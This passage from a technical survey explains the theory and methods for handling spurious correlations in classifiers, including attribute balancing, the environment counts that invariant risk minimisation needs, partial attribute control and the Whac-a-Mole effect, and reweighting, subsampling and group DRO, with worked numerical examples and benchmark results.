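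Balancing each attribute separately imposes only k conditions, which avoids the exponential count, but combinations of attributes can still predict the label. Suppose half of the waterbird pictures show water and a watermark, and the other half show land and no watermark. Half of the landbird pictures show land and a watermark, and the other half show water and no watermark. Background and watermark are each evenly divided within both bird types, but together they identify the bird type in every picture.

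Schwartz and Stanovsky make this point about language with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could fit these phrases by learning what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four pairs. A model that memorised them would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it could only guess the label of "good" alone. Preventing this requires balancing pairs of words as well.

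Schwartz and Stanovsky next illustrate the effect of further balancing with the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is 1 when its two binary inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Across its four cases, each value of a single input appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still learn the function from the pair. Balancing the pairs means adding each case again with the opposite label. Every pair then appears equally often with both labels, so a model can no longer learn the function. In general, balancing all combinations of words up to the length of the longest document removes all information about the label from the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough signal.

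The XOR argument applies when the balanced attributes include the core features. In language they usually do, because the same words can both serve as shortcuts and carry the meaning. In the bird pictures, equalising all combinations of background and watermark would leave the bird fully informative, so the obstacle there is the number of groups.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balancing is undesirable. Texts leave much unstated, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a model that never learned them would have no assumption to use when the context gives no further information. This argument concerns correlations that carry knowledge about the world, so it does not justify keeping a correlation between pneumonia and a hospital's metal token.

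Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing can keep pace with larger models. HellaSWAG, a test of common-sense inference, excludes examples that were easy for the models available when it was built. Accuracy still rose from 47% for the first models to 93% for later ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute such gains to subtler correlations that the filtering missed, although better language understanding would also raise the scores.

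They grant that partial balancing is still useful, because removing some spurious correlations can improve generalisation and may make training more efficient. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two vision-language models, which take images and text as input, became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of spurious correlation when their fine-tuning data contained more examples with spurious correlations. However, they became less accurate on ordinary examples. The benefit of partial balancing also depends on the salience of the attributes left unbalanced, meaning how strongly they influence the model's decision.

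### How many environments invariance methods need

Invariance methods do not need a list of attributes. They use training data divided into environments, such as records from different hospitals, in which the spurious correlations differ in strength. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. This raises the question of how many environments are needed to rule out all the undesired features.

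Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed IRM in 2019, gave a condition for linear models. If the inputs have d dimensions and the learned features have r, then d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments are enough. For d = 100 and r = 10, this is 100 environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the condition doesn't establish which solution IRM will reach or what happens with fewer environments.

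A theorem about invariant risk minimization (IRM) gives an exact threshold for the number of environments it needs. The theorem assumes that, given the label, the core features have the same Gaussian distribution in every environment. The undesired features are also Gaussian and span dₑ dimensions, but their mean and variance differ between environments. The observed input is a linear mixture of the core and undesired features, and each environment supplies unlimited data. Apart from exceptional coincidences in the parameters, the best solution to the IRM problem is the predictor that makes optimal use of the core features alone if and only if the number of environments, E, is greater than dₑ. With dₑ environments or fewer, some predictor that uses undesired features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower error on the training environments than the core-only predictor.

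Suppose, for example, that there are two undesired features with equal, fixed noise. For positive labels, their means are (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in another, and for negative labels the signs are reversed. Each feature alone is more reliable in one environment than in the other, but their sum has a mean of 4 in both. The same classifier based on the sum is therefore optimal in both environments, which makes the sum look like a core feature. In a new environment with means (−3, −1), that classifier would predict the wrong label. Adding a third training environment with means (1, 1) would rule out the sum, because its mean there is only 2, and no other weighted sum of the two features has the same non-zero mean in all three environments. Each environment adds one equation that a weighted sum must satisfy to look like a core feature, so ruling out all such sums takes more environments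 than undesired dimensions.

If each attribute corresponds to one dimension, 20 attributes require 21 environments, far fewer than two million groups. But Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more undesired dimensions than environments. The threshold also depends on linearity. For non-linear models, they constructed a predictor that behaves like a standardly trained model except near the training environments, where it uses only core features. It differs from the ideal predictor on a share of the training data that shrinks exponentially with dₑ, so the difference barely affects IRM's penalty. Yet the predictor can be wrong on almost all data from a sufficiently different test environment where the spurious correlations are reversed. Avoiding this would require training environments that cover nearly all possible ones, and standard training might then do just as well.

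The linear threshold applies to IRM and similar objectives, and other methods can need fewer environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, studied a model in which the variances and correlations of the undesired features also change randomly from one environment to the next. In each round, their method takes a fresh set of environments and keeps only the combinations of features whose variances and correlations, given the label, match across that set. Since each round removes a constant fraction of the undesired dimensions, the total number of environments grows only with the logarithm of dₑ. In the same model, IRM can still fail with dₑ environments or fewer. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) presents a method that needs only a constant number of environments when it compares covariances, and a number proportional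 to dₑ when it compares means. These reductions rely on assumptions about how environments differ, and Chen and colleagues describe a method that needs only a constant number of environments in their own model as extremely brittle.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. They measure diversity by γ, which in the simplest case is the largest difference between any two environments in the mean of an undesired feature. If the core features span c of d dimensions, the number of examples needed from each of E environments is proportional to c(d − c)/(Eγ²). Doubling γ therefore cuts the number of examples needed by three quarters. If the undesired features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the core features.

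In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Their evidence from photographs is less direct. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74% in a "low-diversity" version and 86% in a "high-diversity" one, but the high-diversity version also had no spurious correlation shared by all environments. This made the task easier for any method, and standard training also improved, from 68% to 84%.

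Making the environments more diverse does not fully make up for having too few. The formula assumes that every undesired direction varies between at least some of the environments. The general condition that Zhou and colleagues give for this requires at least d − c + 1 environments, the same threshold as Rosenfeld and colleagues give. Fewer can be enough if the undesired features vary in only a few directions. Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a moderate amount of data. Assuming that a related search problem is hard, no efficient algorithm could find the core feature in these problems from that amount of data.

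### Why some side information is necessary

Because group labels and environments are both hard to obtain, many methods try to infer them from the inputs and labels alone. Lin and colleagues proved that this cannot work in general. In their example, feature A matches the label in 75% of the pooled data and feature B in 85%, with independent errors. The data come in equal parts from two environments, but the examples have no environment labels.

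Two different accounts fit these data. In one, A is the core feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while B matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other account, B is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while A matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both accounts give the same probability for every combination of A, B and label. Any method trained only on the pooled data must therefore produce the same predictor in both cases, and a predictor that relies on one feature alone is wrong in one of them. Environment labels would show which feature's correlation varies. Lin and colleagues extend the result by showing that, for a broad class of data, some other division into core and spurious features always produces the same distribution.

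They tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits. In one dataset the digit's shape was the core feature and its colour the undesired attribute, and in a second dataset the roles were reversed. At test time, the undesired attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL infers environments with the help of a model trained in the standard way, and "learning from failure" (LfF) emphasises examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

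| Method | Environment labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the core feature only | Not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL did well when shape was the core feature and failed when colour was. Methods of this kind depend on an assumption, typically that a model trained in the standard way will rely on the spurious feature. This may hold for a particular dataset, but researchers cannot confirm it from the training data. Lin and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, records that are easier to obtain than complete environment labels, such as the time or place of collection, can be enough to reconstruct useful environments.

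### Controlling a sufficient subset

Not all recorded attributes necessarily need balancing. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, distinguish attributes that directly affect the input from those that do not. In their example of diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina, camera quality changes the picture. A patient's sugar intake may influence the disease, but probably does not otherwise affect the retina's appearance. They proved that if the attributes affecting the input are made independent of the label, for example by reweighting, the best predictor uses only the core features. Its error then stays the same however the correlations with those attributes change, and overlap is necessary only for those attributes.

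To find the subset, Zheng and Makar keep an attribute if it passes two statistical tests. It must be related to the label once the other attributes are known, and the image must contain information about it beyond what the label and the other attributes provide. Such tests are unreliable on raw pixels, so they first train a network to predict the attributes from the image, then use its predictions in the second test.

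One test of the procedure used a version of Waterbirds with 12 recorded attributes. The background matched the bird type in about 75% of training images, and a camera artefact (a set of small black patches) did so in about 65%. The other ten attributes were related to the bird type but did not affect the image. The procedure selected exactly the two real shortcuts in all ten runs, whereas tests on the raw pixels did so in only one. Controlling only those two attributes reduces the number of groups from 8,192 to eight. When the correlations were reversed at test time, the model that controlled the two selected attributes did better than one that controlled all 12.

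The experiment favours the method because ten of the attributes were designed to be invisible. Lighting, camera angle, background and watermark all affect a photograph, and the tests would keep every one of them that is correlated with the label. The method also assumes that the recorded attributes include all the real shortcuts, and that these shortcuts neither cause the label nor result from it. Zheng and Makar acknowledge that overlap may fail again if the tests keep a large subset of the attributes.

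### Generalising to unseen combinations

Training data would not need to fill every group if a model could infer the missing ones. Mahajan and colleagues give conditions under which this is possible. They assume that an image's log-probability, given its label and attributes, is the sum of a term for the label, a term for each attribute and a constant for the group. In Waterbirds, the term for "waterbird" is then the same on land as on water, so three groups determine the fourth. For example, the log-probability for waterbirds on land equals, up to a constant, that for waterbirds on water, minus that for landbirds on water, plus that for landbirds on land.

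Under this assumption, k + 2 suitably chosen groups determine all the others when there are k yes/no attributes and two labels, so 20 attributes require 22 groups. Mahajan and colleagues also considered groups drawn at random. Suppose there are m attributes, now including the label, and each takes d values. For large enough d, 2c(md + d log d) random draws determine all dᵐ groups with probability above 1 − 1/c. The number of groups needed grows almost in proportion to m and d, not exponentially. They also proved that groups outside the set determined in this way cannot be recovered from the assumption alone.

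Their method, compositional risk minimisation, trains a classifier to predict the label and the attributes together as a sum of such terms. It then adjusts the classifier's outputs as if all groups, including the missing ones, were equally common. Mahajan and colleagues tested it by removing one group at a time from the training and validation data and averaging the worst-group accuracies. On Waterbirds the method reached 78.7%, compared with 43.0% for standard training and 42.3% for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains to lower the loss of the worst group. Group DRO had reached 87.3% with no group removed, so its advantage over standard training disappeared when a group was missing. On CelebA, compositional risk minimisation led the next-best method by 14 points with one undesired attribute and by 28.9 points after the researchers added three more attributes.

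The method still needs attribute labels for every training example, and the additive assumption is hard to check in photographs. For example, a swimming duck's feet are under water, which depends on the bird and the background together. Waterbirds contains few such interactions because its birds are pasted onto the backgrounds. On NICO++, which has many more groups, the method's worst-group accuracy was only 40.3%, compared with 35.3% for standard training.

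## What theory predicts when only some attributes are controlled

Because the rarest groups run out of examples so quickly, most remedies in practice control only some undesired attributes. Alavi worked out how a linear classifier behaves when edits to the training examples control only some of these attributes. An edit, such as pasting the same bird onto a new background, changes an undesired attribute of an example and should leave its label correct. Coverage is the set of attributes that the available edits control.

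### The additive rule

Alavi's model has two equally common labels, one core feature and any number of undesired attributes. As before, the core feature points to the correct label with probability p. Attribute j points to the correct label with probability ρⱼ, and all errors are independent given the label. An edit controls an attribute by replacing its value with a fair coin toss. Alavi assumes that every training example is edited to control all the chosen attributes at once.

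In this model, the salience of a feature equals its log-odds of agreeing with the label: s_c = log(p/(1 − p)) for the core feature and sⱼ = log(ρⱼ/(1 − ρⱼ)) for attribute j. After the edits, a controlled attribute agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds are log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and logistic regression with unlimited data gives it no weight. The edits do not change the other features, which keep their previous weights.

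Consider a group of examples in which the core feature is right, the attributes in a set F are reversed (they point to the wrong label) and all other attributes agree with the label. Let K be the set of controlled attributes. The group's margin is

M = s_c + (sum of sⱼ over attributes in neither K nor F) − (sum of sⱼ over attributes in F but not in K).

The classifier is right on the whole group if M is positive and wrong otherwise.

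Suppose the bird indicates the correct label in 90% of training pictures, the background in 95%, and an object beside the bird, such as a boat or a fence, in 80%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table gives each group's margin for every choice of coverage, calculated from unrounded values.

| Reversed attributes | Nothing controlled | Object controlled | Background controlled | Both controlled |
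|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Object | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Background | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Background and object | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

When no attribute is controlled, any two of the three features outweigh the third, so the classifier takes a majority vote. It fails only when the background and the object are both misleading.

Alavi proved the same rule for noiseless data, where the core feature and all the uncontrolled attributes match the label in every training example. Gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, and a feature's salience is the square of its size. Controlled attributes again get no weight if the edits produce a varied enough mix of their values. This is because the classifier maximises the smallest margin, and any weight on controlled attributes would raise the margins of some edited examples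 and lower others.

### Why one group can get worse

The worst group is the one in which every uncontrolled attribute is reversed. Its margin is s_c minus the total salience of the uncontrolled attributes. Controlling one more attribute removes its positive salience from that total, so the worst margin rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall.

Controlling an attribute can hurt other groups. If the attribute agrees with the label in a group, its salience adds to that group's margin, and controlling it removes that contribution. In the example, pictures with only the background reversed have a margin of 0.64, because the bird and the object together outweigh the background. Once the edits control the object, the background outweighs the bird and the margin drops to −0.75. In general, controlling attribute j turns a group's prediction from right to wrong exactly when j agrees with the label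 in that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than sⱼ.

Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another. In the logistic version of the theory, the background's weight is the same before and after, and the background determines more predictions only because an opposing feature is gone. The model therefore does not come to rely more on the remaining shortcut, though the name suggests it does.

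In the noiseless version, the remaining weights grow relative to the length of the weight vector. Alavi gives a case with a core feature of size 1 and attributes of sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Controlling the first attribute raises the relative weight of the second from 0.467 to 0.548 and that of the third from 0.408 to 0.480. But the core feature's weight grows by the same factor, so the growth doesn't change any decisions. The group with the second and third attributes reversed fails because the first attribute no longer supports the correct label. The saliences favouring that label fall from 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 to 1, which is less than the 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 favouring the other label.

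The guarantee about the worst group also does not ensure that accuracy improves. When the edits control only the object, the worst margin improves from −2.13 to −0.75, but a negative margin still means that the model misclassifies every picture in the group. Worst-group accuracy therefore stays at zero, while the number of failing groups rises from one to two and no group's accuracy improves.

Accuracy on data like the training set falls as well. The majority vote is right on 96.7% of such pictures, because the background and the object together can outvote the bird when it points to the wrong label. If the object is controlled, the classifier relies on the background and is right on 95%. If the background or both attributes are controlled, it relies on the bird and is right on 90%. This loss of accuracy comes from noise in the core feature and would disappear if the bird always identified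 the label.

### How much coverage is enough

The model classifies all groups correctly if and only if the core feature's salience exceeds the total salience of the uncontrolled attributes. In the example, controlling the background alone is enough because the bird's salience (2.20) exceeds the object's (1.39), but controlling the object alone is not, because the background's salience is 2.94. The smallest sufficient set is found by adding attributes in decreasing order of salience until the total salience of those left uncontrolled falls below the core feature's.

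Zheng and Makar had already shown that controlling a subset of the recorded attributes can be enough. Their method discards attributes that leave no trace in the input or have no separate relation to the label. Alavi's condition also lets some real shortcuts remain, as long as their combined effect is too weak to outweigh the core feature. The classifier still uses these shortcuts, so its decisions are safe only while their influence stays as it was in training.

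Unequal classes require more coverage. If only a quarter of the pictures show waterbirds, logistic regression adds a constant of log 3 = 1.10 in favour of "landbird". With the background controlled, the margin for waterbirds beside a misleading object falls from 0.81 to 0.81 − 1.10 = −0.29, so controlling the background is no longer enough, as it was with balanced classes.

### Many weak attributes

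The condition depends on a sum over attributes, so attributes that look harmless individually can matter together. For example, noiseless data might have a core feature of salience 1 and twenty attributes of salience 0.09 each, for a total of 1.8. If r of the attributes are reversed, the margin is 1 + 0.09 × (20 − 2r), or 2.8 − 0.18r. The margin is still 0.10 with fifteen reversed but falls to −0.08 with sixteen.

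Every training example in this case has all twenty attributes in agreement with the label. Reversing any one of them lowers the margin from 2.80 to 2.62 and changes no prediction, so a search that reverses one attribute at a time and looks for changed predictions finds nothing. Testing random combinations would not help much either, because a prediction changes only when at least sixteen attributes are reversed, and only 6,196 of the 1,048,576 combinations (about 0.6%) do that. Measuring the change in the classifier's score detects each attribute, which is why Alavi's procedure PEEL ranks edits by that change.

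Controlling nine of the twenty attributes would be enough, because the other eleven have a total salience of 0.99. Controlling only five would not be enough, because the classifier would then fail on groups with fourteen of the remaining fifteen attributes reversed. Before those five were controlled, it classified some of these groups correctly, namely the ones where all five agreed with the label.

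### Edits that change the label

Some edits damage what they should preserve. An image generator asked for a new background may also redraw the bird as another species, and an automatic check may let the picture through with its old label. Suppose that this happens in a random fraction δ of the edited examples. The core feature then agrees with the label with probability p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ, which lowers its salience, while the uncontrolled attributes keep theirs. Let R be the total salience of the uncontrolled attributes and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) the probability whose log-odds are R. Alavi proved that all groups remain correct as long as δ is below

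δ* = (p − σ(R))/(2p − 1).

With only the background controlled, R is the object's 1.39 and σ(R) is 0.8, so δ* = (0.9 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.125. At that rate of bad edits, the bird agrees with the label in 80% of the training examples, the same as the object. With both attributes controlled, R is zero and the tolerance is 0.5, because neither attribute still predicts the label and the bird only has to do better than chance. Controlling more attributes therefore raises the tolerance, but unequal classes lower it. If a quarter of the pictures show waterbirds, the tolerance with both attributes controlled drops from 0.5 to 0.19.

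With noiseless data, there may be no tolerance for bad edits. Suppose that the edits control the background, and that in training every waterbird appears beside a boat and every landbird beside a fence. A bad edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the boat and the label "waterbird". To fit this example, a model that ignores the background must classify a landbird beside a boat as a waterbird. The group with a reversed object also contains landbirds beside boats, so the model must misclassify some of that group. This argument does not depend on linearity.

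Alavi proved the stronger result that a maximum-margin classifier gives the core feature a weight of exactly zero if the data contain one bad edit and a correct edit with the opposite values of the controlled attributes. The classifier then uses only the uncontrolled attributes and is wrong on every example in which they are all reversed. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent, as soon as the classifier fitted that edit.

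The result holds only if the uncontrolled attributes match the label in every training example. One genuine example with a reversed attribute gives the core feature some weight again. A penalty on large weights also helps, because the classifier no longer has to fit every example. In the same simulation, a moderate penalty made up to five bad edits harmless, and a penalty ten times stronger made up to 30 harmless. If the edits control every attribute, a linear classifier cannot fit both the bad edit and its correct counterpart, so the failure cannot arise in this form.

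Other edits change the label on purpose. In language tasks, people often make the smallest rewrite that changes a sentence's correct label, then add the new version with its new label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this practice in a linear model with several core features. Each original and its rewritten version share the undesired attributes but have opposite labels, so those attributes stop predicting the label, even if nobody has identified them. Any core feature that the writers leave unchanged also stops predicting the label. If they turn every "follows" example into a contradiction by inserting "not", the model learns to look for "not" and ignores other evidence.

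Joshi and He proved that partial editing of this kind can be worse than none. In their standardised model, it gives a larger error than no editing if the edited core features carry less than about 77% of the squared strength of all core features. Likewise, in their experiments on natural language inference, a language model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, while one trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3%. Alavi's guarantee that more coverage cannot hurt the worst group applies only to edits that preserve the label.

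### Removing an attribute when data are scarce

Alavi's model assumes logistic regression with unlimited data. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied the opposite situation, with fewer training examples than features. Their linear regression uses the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. The target is a noiseless weighted sum of the core features. Removing the undesired attribute can reduce accuracy even though it is another weighted sum of the same features and so adds no information.

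Their smallest example has two core features, each with a true weight of 2, and an attribute equal to the first feature plus α times the second. The single training point has core values (1, 0), so its attribute is 1 and its target is 2. Without the attribute, the shortest weight vector that fits this point is (2, 0). With the attribute, the shortest vector puts a weight of 1 on the first core feature and 1 on the attribute, which lowers the squared length from 4 to 2. Because the attribute includes α times the second feature, this model's effective core weights are (2, α). The true second weight is 2, so deleting the attribute increases the error if α is between 0 and 4 and reduces it if α is outside that range.

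The training example contains no information about the second feature, so the data are not enough to determine which case holds. Khani and Liang also proved that deleting the attribute can raise or lower the error, depending on the core features, even when the data are balanced so that the attribute and the target are independent in both training and test data. In one of their examples, the regression gives the attribute a weight of 1/3 even though it has the same value in both training examples.

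With two undesired attributes, deleting one can make the model rely more on the other. Khani and Liang show this in an example with three core features, each with a true weight of 2. The first attribute equals the first core feature minus three times the second, and the second attribute equals the first core feature minus three times the third. The single training example has core values (1, 0, 0), so both attributes are 1 and the target is 2. The solution with the smallest norm gives each attribute a weight of 2/3. Deleting the second attribute raises the first attribute's weight to 1.

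This mechanism differs from Alavi's, but its effect on the worst case is similar. Both attributes help fit the training example, and when one is removed, the other takes over part of its contribution. The core feature's direct weight also rises from 2/3 to 1, but this does not cancel the harm, because the target is a number rather than one of two labels. The prediction becomes more sensitive to the first attribute alone, moving by 1 instead of 2/3 when that attribute rises by one unit, even though it becomes less sensitive to the two together, moving by 1 instead of 4/3 when both rise by one unit.

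Khani and Liang looked for these effects in small neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs. The networks predicted whether a person wore lipstick, and some also received the presence of earrings as an input. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. It raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% among people with earrings but no lipstick, and lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% among people with both. In a second comparison, where the networks started with both earrings and hair colour as inputs, removing hair colour reduced accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

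That last group was the worst of the four that Khani and Liang measured. Its decline does not contradict Alavi's guarantee, because the guarantee covers groups defined by every attribute and these four ignore hair colour. The drop is also small, and the networks meet few of the theory's conditions.

With unlabelled data, a model can stop using an attribute directly and still keep its useful information. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model without that input on the original and newly labelled photographs. The second model recovered most of the overall accuracy, reaching 83.2%, and kept an accuracy of 58.7% for people with earrings but no lipstick. In their linear setting, they proved that the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, without using the attribute directly.

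### How realistic the assumptions are

Alavi's rule applies only when the attributes' errors are independent given the label. Real attributes often occur together, as boats and water do. In the extreme case, two attributes always agree with each other and match the label 95% of the time. Their combined salience is 2.94, which a classifier might split into 1.47 each. If the core feature has a salience of 2.20, reversing one attribute does not cause an error. If edits then control the first attribute, the second takes on the full 2.94, and reversing it alone causes an error. The margin with both reversed is −0.75 before and after the edits, so they do not improve the worst case.

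Some evidence suggests that attributes share weight in deep networks. *MiMu* (2025) reports that an image classifier relied less on the background when its training pictures also contained watermarks that predicted the label. Adding an independent attribute would leave the background's weight unchanged in Alavi's logistic model but can reduce it in Khani and Liang's regression.

The prediction that controlling the background is sufficient assumes that every training example is edited. If only half the pictures get a random background, the background still agrees with the label in 72.5% of the training data and keeps a salience of 0.97. The margin with both attributes reversed is then 2.20 − 0.97 − 1.39 = −0.16, so controlling the background is no longer sufficient. Bad edits also do more damage when only half the examples are edited. In one of Alavi's simulations, with three of five attributes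 controlled, the classifier tolerated a bad-edit rate of 24% when every example was edited and 6% when half were. The tolerance formula also assumes that bad edits occur at random, but an automatic check that relies on the background may accept them mainly for certain backgrounds.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the classifier receives a single, ready-made core feature of fixed salience. A deep network has to construct its core features from pixels or words, and the attributes present during training can affect how well it does so. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, for example, an easy attribute keeps a network from learning a more complex core feature. Controlling an attribute could then make the core feature more salient as well as remove a competitor, so the additive rule would underestimate the benefit. If the network never learns the core feature, controlling every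 attribute leaves it with no feature to use. In Alavi's image experiments, however, adding up the effects of single reversals closely predicted accuracy on combinations, even in deep networks.

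## How reweighting, group-robust training and last-layer retraining work

Unlike edits, which change the examples themselves, reweighting, group-robust training and last-layer retraining change how much each example counts, either in training the whole network or in fitting only its final classifier. Most of these methods are designed to imitate balanced data, so they require a known or estimated group label for each example.

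### Upweighting and resampling

Upweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually the number of training examples divided by the number in the example's group. Every group then has the same total weight in the loss.

Suppose two attributes each agree with the label in 95% of examples, independently of each other. The table shows one group for each of the four patterns of agreement, without splitting the groups further by label.

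| Attributes that agree with the label | Share of examples | Weight | Times each example appears in one balanced pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90.25% | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| Only the first | 4.75% | 21.1 | 5.3 |
| Only the second | 4.75% | 21.1 | 5.3 |
| Neither | 0.25% | 400 | 100 |

In a training set the size of Waterbirds, the 0.25% group has 12 images, and reweighting makes each count as much as 361 images from the largest group. Resampling has the same effect on average, but it draws from each group equally often instead of multiplying losses. In one pass of 4,795 draws, the network trains on each of the 12 images about 100 times and skips most images in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues used resampling for their weighted baseline because an earlier study had found it more effective than similar methods.

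Example weights can lose their effect if training continues for long enough. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) explain that logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin separator on data it can fit perfectly, and multiplying an example's loss by 400 does not move that separator. Reweighting therefore needs regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters or early stopping. When they allowed only weakly regularised models, the worst-group accuracy of group resampling fell by an average of 12 points across four datasets.

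Early stopping also makes resampling behave like discarding data. According to Idrissi and colleagues, k draws with replacement from N examples include an average of N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k) distinct examples. One balanced pass through CelebA would include only about 44% of the images of non-blond people, but it would use each image of a blond man about 29 times.

If a third attribute also agreed with the label 95% of the time, a training set of 4,795 images would contain on average only 0.6 images in which all three attributes disagree with the label, and reweighting cannot help a group that has no images.

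### Subsampling to the smallest group

SUBG randomly discards examples once, before training, until every group is the same size as the smallest one. It then trains in the standard way. It needs group labels for the whole training set.

The table shows how much data remains in four common benchmarks and in MultiCelebA. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built MultiCelebA from CelebA in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*. Its label is whether a face has high cheekbones, and its undesired attributes are gender and age, each of which follows the correlation with the label in 95.3% of examples. In MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the attribute is the presence of a negation word. For CivilComments, the attribute here is whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

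| Dataset | Groups | Smallest group | Training examples | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 56 | 4,795 | 224 (4.7%) |
| CelebA | 4 | 1,387 | 162,770 | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 1,521 | 206,175 | 9,126 (4.4%) |
| CivilComments | 4 | 12,731 | 269,038 | 50,924 (18.9%) |
| MultiCelebA | 8 | 40 | 66,952 | 320 (0.5%) |

Subsampling depends less on regularisation than reweighting does because it removes examples that would otherwise determine the maximum-margin separator. The subsampling method SUBG lost 1.5 points when only weakly regularised models were allowed. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it came within two points of group DRO on average and trained about seven times faster. They suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the extra data that subsampling discards. The networks had been pretrained on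 large general datasets, which probably helps explain why 224 bird pictures were enough.

SUBG did much worse than group DRO on MultiNLI, where only 7% of the examples contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that completely removing such a mild correlation was not worth losing so much data.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights do not ensure equal performance, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training according to each group's loss. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g of a model with parameters θ, the objective is

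minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ).

The largest of several numbers is also the largest weighted average of them, so an equivalent objective is

minimise over θ the maximum over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ),

where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The training algorithm updates θ and q in turn. It picks a group at random, draws an example from it and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size. It then rescales all the weights to sum to 1 and takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

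Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2, with η = 0.1. After one update per group, the group with the highest loss has a weight of 0.28. If the losses did not change, its weight would reach 0.91 after 20 updates per group. In practice, the extra weight should lower that group's loss, which slows the growth of its weight.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some fixed set of weights leads to the same solution as group-robust training, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, suitable fixed weights may not exist. In their example with two data points, one solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

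Group DRO also depends on regularisation. A large network can reduce the loss on every training example almost to zero, even if it has only memorised the rare ones. The worst group's loss is then also close to zero, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. On CelebA with ordinary regularisation, group DRO and standard training had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Under this penalty, standard training did poorly on the rare group, while group DRO kept training accuracy on that group high and reached 86.7% on the worst group in the test set.

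Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test performance is larger for small groups than for large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. With C = 4, the smaller groups did better but the larger ones did worse.

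More groups make the optimisation slower, at least in the worst case. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the expected error after T steps is at most proportional to m√((a + b log m)/T), where m is the number of groups and a and b are constants. The number of steps that guarantees a given error therefore grows slightly faster than m². Going from 4 groups to 2,048, as with ten attributes, would multiply that number by at least 262,144. Because the bound is an upper limit, training may need far fewer steps.

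The network can memorise very small groups early in training. Kim and colleagues found that group DRO reduced the weight of the rarest MultiCelebA groups, which had 110 and 40 images, because the training loss on those groups was already low. Strong penalties had worked with one attribute but did not solve this problem in their experiments with several.

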